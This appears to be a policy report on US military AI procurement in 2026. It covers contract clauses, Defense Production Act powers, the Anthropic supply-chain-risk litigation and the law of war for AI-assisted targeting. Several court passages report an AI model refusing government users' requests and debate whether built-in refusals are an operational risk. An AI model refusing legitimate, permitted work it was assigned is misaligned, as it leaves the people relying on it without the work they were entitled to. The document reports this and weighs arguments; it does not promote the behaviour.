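In the January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. Under such a clause, a supplier may not prohibit any lawful military use. The Department of War memorandum also calls for models "free from usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military uses.

Michael argues that the Pentagon's safeguards must override a company's. He told investors to imagine the military relying on an AI agent that suddenly stops because of a safeguard its developer built in, and said, "That's a risk I cannot take." He also wants military commands, not suppliers, to decide what models are for. He says the Pentagon still follows the AI ethics principles it adopted during Trump's first term. One can also argue for his position on democratic grounds, because voters can remove a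 president but not the head of an AI company.

The companies mainly worry that the law permits things they consider dangerous. Warren, who shares this concern, points out that no US law bans lethal autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information. Holland & Knight also see a conflict with the rules companies set for their other customers, and suggest that some companies may need a separate military product.

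The Pentagon has the stronger argument about who should make military policy, but an elected government's permission does not make a model good at a task. A developer should be able to warn that its model cannot reliably identify people from drone footage, just as a lorry manufacturer can state a maximum load without setting military policy. A contract could treat such technical limits separately from moral objections. The clause alone would not solve Michael's problem either, because a model trained to refuse a request will keep refusing it until someone changes the model.

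The first draft from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, similarly required AI systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes". The GSA later removed this requirement, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that had commented on the draft.

### The "unbiased AI" templates

In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Such models should answer factual questions accurately, admit uncertainty and not manipulate their answers to favour an ideology. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), from the White House budget office, turned the order into purchasing instructions.

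The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026. It contains a form for choosing how much a supplier must disclose, standard language for inviting bids, and contract clauses (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Officials must follow the White House principles but may adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase.

A supplier has 15 business days to respond if the Pentagon sends it written notice of an apparent violation, for example after an intelligence analyst reports that its model keeps leaving one side's casualties out of summaries. The templates treat compliance as a material part of the contract, MeriTalk reports, and the White House memo says that a supplier's refusal to correct a fault should allow an agency to end the contract for default. Suppliers may also have to provide information about training, tests and content filters. The guidance also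 covers relevant subcontractors.

Hegseth's reason is that ideological "tuning" could stop a model from giving truthful answers. The military needs accurate answers, but neutrality is harder to define. Mark Dalton, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends which targets to attack first. Two well-informed officers can disagree on such questions without either being biased.

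Companies also worry about vague rules and the cost of complying. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly, which could deter smaller, nontraditional contractors. Deterring them would undermine a main purpose of other transaction agreements. GSA imposed a simpler duty to use reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*. The GSA clause took effect on 19 October, the day before the Pentagon issued its templates.

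The White House requirements do not cover models on national security systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The budget office encourages agencies to apply the principles to those systems where feasible. The Vanguard USA could not establish how the Pentagon's templates treat them in *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. If the templates include the same exemption, their disclosure rules will be strictest for office software and optional for many of the models closest to combat.

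### Suppliers that the Pentagon can replace

Hegseth also told programme managers to insist on modular systems, in which a standard interface connects each component to the rest. Logistics software might send all its questions to a model through one such interface, so that the Pentagon could replace Gemini with ChatGPT without rebuilding the software. Suppliers have to document their interfaces well enough for another company to connect its product without the main contractor's help.

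This lets the military switch quickly to a better model and reduces its dependence on one supplier. It also strengthens the Pentagon's position on "any lawful use", because a company that is easy to replace has less power to insist on limits.

The companies have to reveal more about how their products fit together, and they may lose income from customers who stay because switching is too much trouble. Holland & Knight advises them to negotiate software rights that protect their models' designs and trade secrets. The companies' objection to disclosure is reasonable where an interface would expose how a model works, but weaker where secrecy mainly keeps customers from leaving.

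When the military replaces one model with another, it has to test the whole system again, because instructions and agents that work well with one model may fail with another. Courtney gives the example of a maintenance AI that the Air Force has certified for aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, its testers would not even have to read the Air Force's evidence. Modular interfaces will save less time than Hegseth hopes unless the services also agree on tests.

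### Early access to unreleased models

Some cooperation starts before a product is available to buy. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily show new models to the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The agencies involved include the Treasury, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

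Officials first develop classified tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities and decide how capable it must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government can choose together. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives 1 August as the deadline for designing this arrangement.

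Early access could give defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before criminals or foreign hackers have a comparable tool. A developer risks a leak of its most valuable product, so the order provides for protections on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. It also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes. A company may still hesitate to refuse access to a government that is also its customer.

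This 30-day period is separate from the Pentagon's goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. Tests of hacking ability may help officials decide how closely to guard a model, but they would not show whether it can plan supplies or read an intelligence report correctly.

### AI Forge

Many military problems have no obvious commercial market. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, run a research programme on such problems called AI Forge. They work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI.

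The organisers brought together frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 Pentagon and intelligence agencies. The resulting report sets out 15 research challenges in three areas, according to the NSF:

- **Interpretability:** making a system's decisions understandable to the people who operate it.
- **Control:** finding strong evidence that a model stays within set limits, and keeping meaningful human control over more capable systems.
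- **Adversarial robustness:** building AI that still works when an enemy deliberately tries to deceive or disrupt it.

University teams are to lead the projects, and a forum run by a nonprofit is meant to fund and guide them. The companies can contribute models, computing power and expertise, while officials supply the problems. The organisers planned to launch the forum in summer 2026 and revise the challenges every six months.

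Hegseth wants to accept the risks of "imperfect alignment" for speed, but AI Forge is meant to reduce some of those risks. How much it can reduce them will depend on what the companies share. A university team can test how a model responds to hostile inputs through an ordinary paid account, but much interpretability research requires examining the model's internal calculations, which the team can do only with the weights or special access from the developer.

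## What the US government can compel, seize or exclude

If a frontier AI company refuses the Pentagon's terms, officials can do more than find another supplier. They can order the company to serve the government first, keep some of its information secret or exclude it from military work. Taking over the company or its model weights would be much harder, and the president would probably need a new law. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both compulsion and exclusion, then chose exclusion. The court cases that followed are the best guide to how far these powers reach.

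### Four powers in the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, early in the Korean War. Its strongest everyday tool is the priority order, which requires a company to accept a defence contract and carry it out before its other work. The Pentagon routinely issues these by putting a rating on an order. If it places a rated order for GPU servers, the server maker has to put the same rating on its own order for chips, and Nvidia has to ship those chips ahead of the ones a cloud company ordered earlier. The cloud company cannot win damages from Nvidia for the delay. The Pentagon still has to pay for the servers, so it needs an appropriation as well as a rating. The rating also does not bind the factories in Taiwan that make most advanced chips.

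The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, such as by reserving part of every cloud company's GPU capacity for defence. To control the distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential, and that meeting defence needs without such control would seriously disrupt that market. Presidents have rarely allocated anything since the Cold War, although the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the power in 2020 to limit exports of masks and gloves.

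Another part of the act, Title III, funds industrial capacity through loans, grants and promises to buy. In February 2026 Trump opened this money to makers of military clothing and textiles, according to the industry's trade group, NCTO (*U.S. Textile Industry Applauds Presidential Determination Granting Access To Key Defense Funding*, 2026). In October the government used DPA funds for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call (*Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the free-market Cato Institute, Grabow argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. With textiles and a pipeline already eligible, the government could easily justify funding a power station for a military data centre.

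The act also lets competitors cooperate under government supervision where competition law might otherwise forbid it. Trump used this power for munitions in June 2026. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* quotes a Pentagon official, Michael Cadenazzi, who wanted companies from across the industry to help solve "nasty issues in the supply chain". AI developers could use a similar agreement to share details of attacks on their models or to pool computing power. Because these agreements are voluntary, they would not help against a company that refused to join.

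Most of the act is temporary, though the power to approve voluntary agreements is permanent. In 2018 Congress renewed the temporary parts until 30 September 2025. It must have extended them since, because Trump could not otherwise have opened the textile funding in February. The end date of the current extension is unclear, and the October pipeline money does not establish it, because agencies can keep paying out funds they committed earlier.

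### Whether the act could force a company to supply or retrain a model

President Biden's 2023 executive order used the act to make developers of the most powerful AI models report their training plans and safety tests, until Trump revoked it. Hegseth went much further on 24 February 2026, when he warned Anthropic that the Pentagon might use the act to make it provide Claude without restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He never carried out the threat, so no court has ruled on it.

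The government could most easily defend an order for a model the company already sells, because it would be asking for an existing service, at the normal price, ahead of other customers.

The government's power to order the same model without its usage limits is more doubtful. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not accept the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, and an AI company could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. But officials can rewrite those rules, and the act contains no such exception.

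Retraining a model to remove its refusals would mean creating something new, which may be harder to compel under the Defense Production Act. In the government's favour, the act covers services needed to develop critical technology and applies to anyone the president finds capable of the work. In March 2020 Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators, which was not its usual business, but the company was already preparing to make them, so the order did not test the act against an unwilling company. The current rules also let a supplier refuse an order for a service it does not perform. A judge would struggle to tell whether reluctant engineers had retrained a model as well as they could, which is harder to check than whether a factory has shipped a part.

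The act therefore gives the Pentagon a good claim to be served first and a much weaker one to decide how a model behaves.

### Secrecy powers

The ordinary classification system, with levels such as secret and top secret, applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls. If the Pentagon adapts a model with secret intelligence reports, it can classify the resulting weights. It cannot simply classify a model that a company built with its own money and data. The Pentagon has more influence once the company wants classified contracts, because the company and its staff then need security clearances and must follow the accompanying rules.

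Invention secrecy orders can cover private work. Under a 1951 law, the patent office must keep an application secret if a defence agency finds that publishing the invention would harm national security. The inventor may not disclose the invention and can go to prison for doing so deliberately, but can claim compensation. An order normally lasts a year, and officials can renew it. About 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years. They are less useful for controlling AI because the process begins with a patent application, and developers usually keep their weights and training methods secret instead of applying for patents.

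The Atomic Energy Act goes furthest. It restricts information on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material from the moment the information exists, even if no official has classified it. The government maintains that this covers private research too. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after others published similar material. The higher courts therefore never decided whether the restriction is compatible with free speech.

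A language model that could produce accurate weapons designs might fall under the act, even if its developer had trained it only on public documents. But the act does not cover AI in general. Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI to make training methods for frontier models secret from the moment of discovery. That law would affect thousands of researchers at companies and universities, rather than a small number of weapons specialists.

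### The limits on seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike over pay. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The managers stayed in place but had to follow the government's instructions. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

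Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. Congress had considered a seizure power for labour disputes in 1947 and rejected it. Two laws allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them. Truman's role as commander in chief did not let him take private property to keep the mills running.

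Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that courts now use more than Black's. He measured a president's power by what Congress has done:

| What Congress has done | The president's power | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | Strongest | Officials take over a company under a new law that allows it and provides for payment |
| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain, and dependent on events | The president orders a company to shut down a model during a cyberattack that no law foresaw |
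| Opposed it, openly or by implication | Weakest | The president takes a company's weights after Congress has voted down a bill to allow it |

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last row. A president's seizure of an AI company by executive order today might belong there too. One of the two seizure laws Black mentioned was the DPA, which included a power to requisition property until Congress let that power expire in 1953. A court could infer that Congress does not want presidents to have it, though government lawyers would reply that letting a power lapse is different from forbidding its use.

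They could also look to older laws still in force. The 1948 draft act, the other law in Black's opinion, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. It covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for military use, which describes an artillery shell better than a general-purpose model, although a special military version of a model would come closer. Another statute allows the government to seize factories in wartime or when war is imminent. Congress wrote these laws for manufacturers, so a president who used them to copy model weights would be relying on an untested reading.

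### Compensation and free speech

The Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, which usually means the property's market value. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. Model weights that a company keeps confidential would probably qualify.

The value of seized model weights would be very hard to agree on. If officials copied the weights, the company could still sell access to the original. It might lose only its sales to the government, or almost everything if the copy leaked. The whole company would be easier to value but much more expensive to take over, probably costing several times the Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI infrastructure. Payment also doesn't make an unauthorised seizure legal, so Truman would still have lost if he had offered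 the steel companies a fair price.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech may give AI companies another defence. Some American courts have treated computer code as expression, and the Supreme Court has protected the choices that newspapers and social media companies make about what to publish. An AI company could argue that it makes a similar choice when it decides what its model will output, and that an order to retrain the model would force the company to express the government's views.

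This argument is strong for a chatbot that answers questions about politics but weaker for software that sorts radar signals, whose output is closer to a measurement than an opinion. The government also has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, because a buyer can normally specify the product it wants. The free-speech group FIRE (2026) supported Anthropic in court, arguing that protecting the company's First Amendment rights would protect all Americans. But the judge who ruled for Anthropic relied on the company's public statements and did not decide whether a model's design is speech.

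### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, they had access to Claude Gov, a set of versions for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's military customers could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but throughout this period the company's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without human involvement.

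In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael emailed each other drafts of the contract from December until early March.

Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, which could include sorting through the personal data the Pentagon already buys in bulk. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

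The Pentagon said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides disagreed over who decides what a contract's prohibitions cover, such as whether a particular search counts as "mass surveillance". The Pentagon did not want a supplier to make that decision in the middle of an operation.

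Two incidents made Michael more suspicious. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the military would have to call them in real time to get permission for an exception. An Anthropic executive had also asked another contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and there is no evidence that the company tried to stop it.

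Events then moved quickly:

- **24 February:** Hegseth meets Amodei, praises Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and calls Anthropic's concerns understandable. He gives the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he will exclude it as a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the DPA.
- **26 February:** Amodei says publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
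- **27 February:** More than an hour before the deadline, Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase them out. Shortly afterwards Hegseth announces that no military contractor may do any business with Anthropic.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally designates the company a supply-chain risk.
- **4 March:** Anthropic receives the notice. The same morning, Michael emails Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."
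- **9 March:** Anthropic sues in two courts.

Agencies with no role in combat followed Trump's order too. The Treasury, the federal housing finance agency and the health department announced that they were ending or disabling their use of Claude, and the NNSA told its teams to pause work that used it. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with the company. Anthropic estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stood.

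### Two laws, two courts

A supply-chain risk designation normally protects the government from a supplier whose equipment might contain a hidden fault or a back door for spies. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and each has its own process for court review (Mondaq, *Two Courts, Two Postures*).

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence authorisation act that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
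| Scope | The Pentagon's national security systems | Purchases of information technology across the federal government |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Less drastic measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The same |
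| Where a company sues | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August | Lost on 25 September |

The early rulings also went in opposite directions. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under section 3252. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. The appeals judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the risk of a court managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did not rule at that stage on whether the designation was lawful.

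### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin's final decision of 27 August went against the government on nearly every point. She read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, and reasoned that a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary trying to subvert a system. The Pentagon had not sent Congress the discussion of less drastic measures that the law requires. It could simply have stopped buying from Anthropic through its normal procedures.

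The technical evidence also weakened the Pentagon's case. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's witnesses said that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it to a national security system, or see what users type. To change a model's behaviour, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it. The government offered no contrary evidence. It argued instead that a future model might contain hidden faults, but Lin noted that the same is true of any supplier's AI.

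That left the Pentagon's loss of trust in Anthropic, which the memo linked to the company's statements to the press. Lin concluded that officials had retaliated against protected speech. She cited Trump and Hegseth's language and the timing, one day after Amodei's public refusal. She also thought the officials' behaviour was inconsistent with real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use the DPA, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national defence. Michael was close to a deal with the company the day after its designation, and in April officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills.

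Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, because officials had shown no emergency. A short exchange might have corrected their mistake about how Claude works. The government admitted that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin rejected one claim, that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

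The Pentagon's supporters think she underestimated its practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Commanders have good reason to want certainty, but this is mainly a reason to buy from another supplier. It does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude.

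### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. Much of the decision concerned the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that it must involve bad intentions, like the sabotage and malicious functions listed beside it. The majority disagreed, reasoning that Anthropic manipulates how its product works when it deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, however "noble" its intentions. They held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

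Katsas also found the risk realistic. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about a critical defence system that would "fail to engage". A well-meant refusal could be as dangerous as sabotage for a crew relying on such a system.

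At least one of those refusals is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to Lin, it occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. The two courts also emphasised different facts about Anthropic's control. Lin relied on the company's inability to change a model after delivery, while Katsas was concerned with what it could build in beforehand. Both can be true, in which case much depends on how well the Pentagon's own tests would reveal an unwanted refusal.

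The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest its exclusion, as section 4713 allows the government to act first in urgent cases. On free speech, it concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company campaigns for AI regulation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

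Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor can "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

One change in the law's wording supports Katsas. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in the earlier law, and judges normally assume that such a change means something. Henderson explains the law's purpose better, and her warning about its breadth is hard to dismiss because nearly every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The requirement that no less drastic measure be available should limit the power, but it offers little protection if judges mostly accept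 the secretary's word that it has been met.

### Where the appeals stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court. The petition's main arguments, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, are that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, that Hegseth bypassed the law's procedures, that the ruling contradicts the court's earlier decisions on fair notice, and that the judges ignored evidence of retaliation.

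The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November. It said that the case raises no legal questions of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to reconcile with the majority's reading of "any person". The court had not announced a decision by late November.

Appeals courts rarely grant requests for rehearing by the full court, but Anthropic has a better chance than most. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, notes that in three major cases since 2018, the full D.C. Circuit has reversed panels that sided with the president's administration, and expects it to take this case too. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried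 about. If Anthropic loses, it can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

The government's appeal against Lin's temporary March order is before a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco. Both sides had agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It may no longer matter much, since Lin's final judgment has replaced the temporary order. The government would have to appeal separately to overturn that judgment, and it is unclear whether it has done so.

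### What a supplier can and cannot insist on

For now, both rulings are in force. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but it cannot stop them from using Claude elsewhere. For example, an aircraft manufacturer can use Claude to design a civilian airliner but has to keep it out of its fighter jet contract. Other federal agencies may buy Claude.

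The courts agree that a supplier has no right to sell to the Pentagon on its own terms. Neither ruling forces Anthropic to drop its restrictions, so a company can still refuse particular military uses if it is willing to lose the Pentagon's business. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the company may also lose the business of contractors that would have used its model in their military work. The D.C. Circuit hears direct challenges under section 4713, so the Pentagon can rely on this reading unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it.

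It is less clear what would happen to a company that restricted military use only in its contract, without training its model to refuse those uses. Katsas based much of his reasoning on Anthropic's ability to enforce its terms through training. If training is what makes a supplier a risk, a company with moral objections would be safest putting them only in the contract. The restrictions would then depend on Pentagon staff obeying the contract, and the company would have no technical protection if they did not.

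The ruling also affects companies on good terms with the Pentagon, such as OpenAI, which runs its own safeguards on classified networks. A filter that blocks a request changes how the product works at least as directly as training does. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement, but a later secretary who disliked it could cite the Anthropic decision. That secretary would still have to find that national security required an exclusion and that no milder measure would work.

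Neither court decided whether the DPA could force a company to supply or retrain a model. If the full D.C. Circuit rules for Anthropic, a future secretary may have more reason to try using the DPA this way, because it would be harder to threaten a company with exclusion.

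## Legal limits on military use

An "any lawful use" clause prevents a supplier from limiting what soldiers do with a model, so the remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own rules. Treaties, the Constitution and acts of Congress bind Hegseth, but he or the president can rewrite Pentagon policy, including the main rules on autonomous weapons.

### Duties in every attack

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, whatever technology they use. Three of its duties matter most when soldiers choose targets:

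- **Distinction:** They may attack fighters and military objectives, such as a tank or an ammunition store, but may not target civilians.
- **Proportionality:** They may not attack if they expect civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
- **Precautions:** They must do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if they learn that the target is civilian.

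Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these duties in detail. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts that the basic duties bind it as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states. An order to speed up AI cannot suspend these duties, and a soldier who deliberately bombs civilians commits a war crime even if a superior ordered it.

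No person approves each strike by an autonomous weapon, so its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that this makes it harder to comply with the rules protecting civilians, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

### What a weapons review examines

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It binds the protocol's 174 parties, which include China, Russia, Ukraine, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and every EU member. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Iran are not parties. The Pentagon has nevertheless required legal reviews of its weapons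 since 1974 under its own policy.

The reviewing lawyers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They then ask whether it would by its nature cause needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a particular military target and limit its effects. For a weapon that uses AI, the answer to the last question depends on test results. Software that reliably recognises tanks in open desert may confuse them with lorries in a city, so the lawyers might approve it for use in the desert but not in cities.

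A legal review covers a weapon's expected use and cannot make a particular strike lawful. It can also go out of date when developers replace the model inside the weapon, which is a problem for a military that wants new models within 30 days. In a memorandum on counter-drone weapons, the Pentagon told its lawyers to generally finish reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information and to share the results between services. The memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Sharing reviews avoids duplicate work, but a system that is safe at a remote base may endanger airliners near a city.

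Lawyers also disagree on whether targeting software that does not fire anything itself needs a weapons review. The words "means or method of warfare" are broad enough to include such software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

### A language model that ranks targets

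Suppose an officer gives a language model hundreds of intelligence reports and asks it to rank 40 possible targets. The model puts a warehouse first and describes it as a rocket store. The law applies at several points:

1. **Before the unit receives the software:** If the military treats it as a weapon or a means of warfare, lawyers review it using tests that resemble the planned use. Otherwise it may get only the ordinary checks for military software.
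2. **When the officer reads the list:** Distinction requires a decision about what the warehouse is. First place on the list is not evidence that it holds rockets, because the model may have misread a report or invented one.
3. **Before approval:** The duty of precaution requires the officer to verify the target as far as feasible, for instance by opening the original reports and asking for new images.
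4. **When weighing the attack:** Proportionality requires an estimate of how many people in the neighbouring flats might die. If the model ranks targets only by military value, its first choice could be the one the officer has most reason to reject.
5. **When choosing the weapon and time:** A smaller bomb at night might destroy the rockets after the workers have gone home.
6. **Until the bomb lands:** If a bus stops outside and there is still time, the officer must cancel or delay the strike.

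An officer's decision to attack is legally judged on the information reasonably available at the time. An officer who makes an honest and reasonable mistake does not commit a war crime, so a faulty model could contribute to civilian deaths without anyone committing a crime. The state can still be responsible for an unlawful attack, but investigators would need records of the model's output and what the officer checked.

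The third step can fail without any AI error. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children. Later reporting suggests that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to AI, and the Pentagon had not published a completed investigation when the Just Security article appeared.

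Language models already play some part in targeting. Just Security quotes a sworn statement from June 2026 in which the head of the Pentagon's AI office said that a government version of Grok had contributed to work in Maven for the strikes on Iran. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether Grok ranked targets or did something more routine, such as summarising documents.

### Directive 3000.09

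The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the deputy defence secretary, Ashton Carter, first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current version, from January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike.

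Most lethal autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval from senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, must all agree before formal development begins. In the second round, before the weapon reaches troops, the under secretary for acquisition replaces Michael. The officials must confirm that the weapon works in realistic conditions, stays within set limits of time and area, and has passed a legal review.

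Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, such as those that attack only targets an operator has selected and supervised systems that protect ships and bases from sudden missile attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need. The public knows little about how often the Pentagon uses these exemptions and waivers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

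The warehouse model would not need the senior review, because the officer chooses the target. This is the directive's largest gap for frontier AI, since a language model is more likely to advise an officer than to steer a missile. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them.

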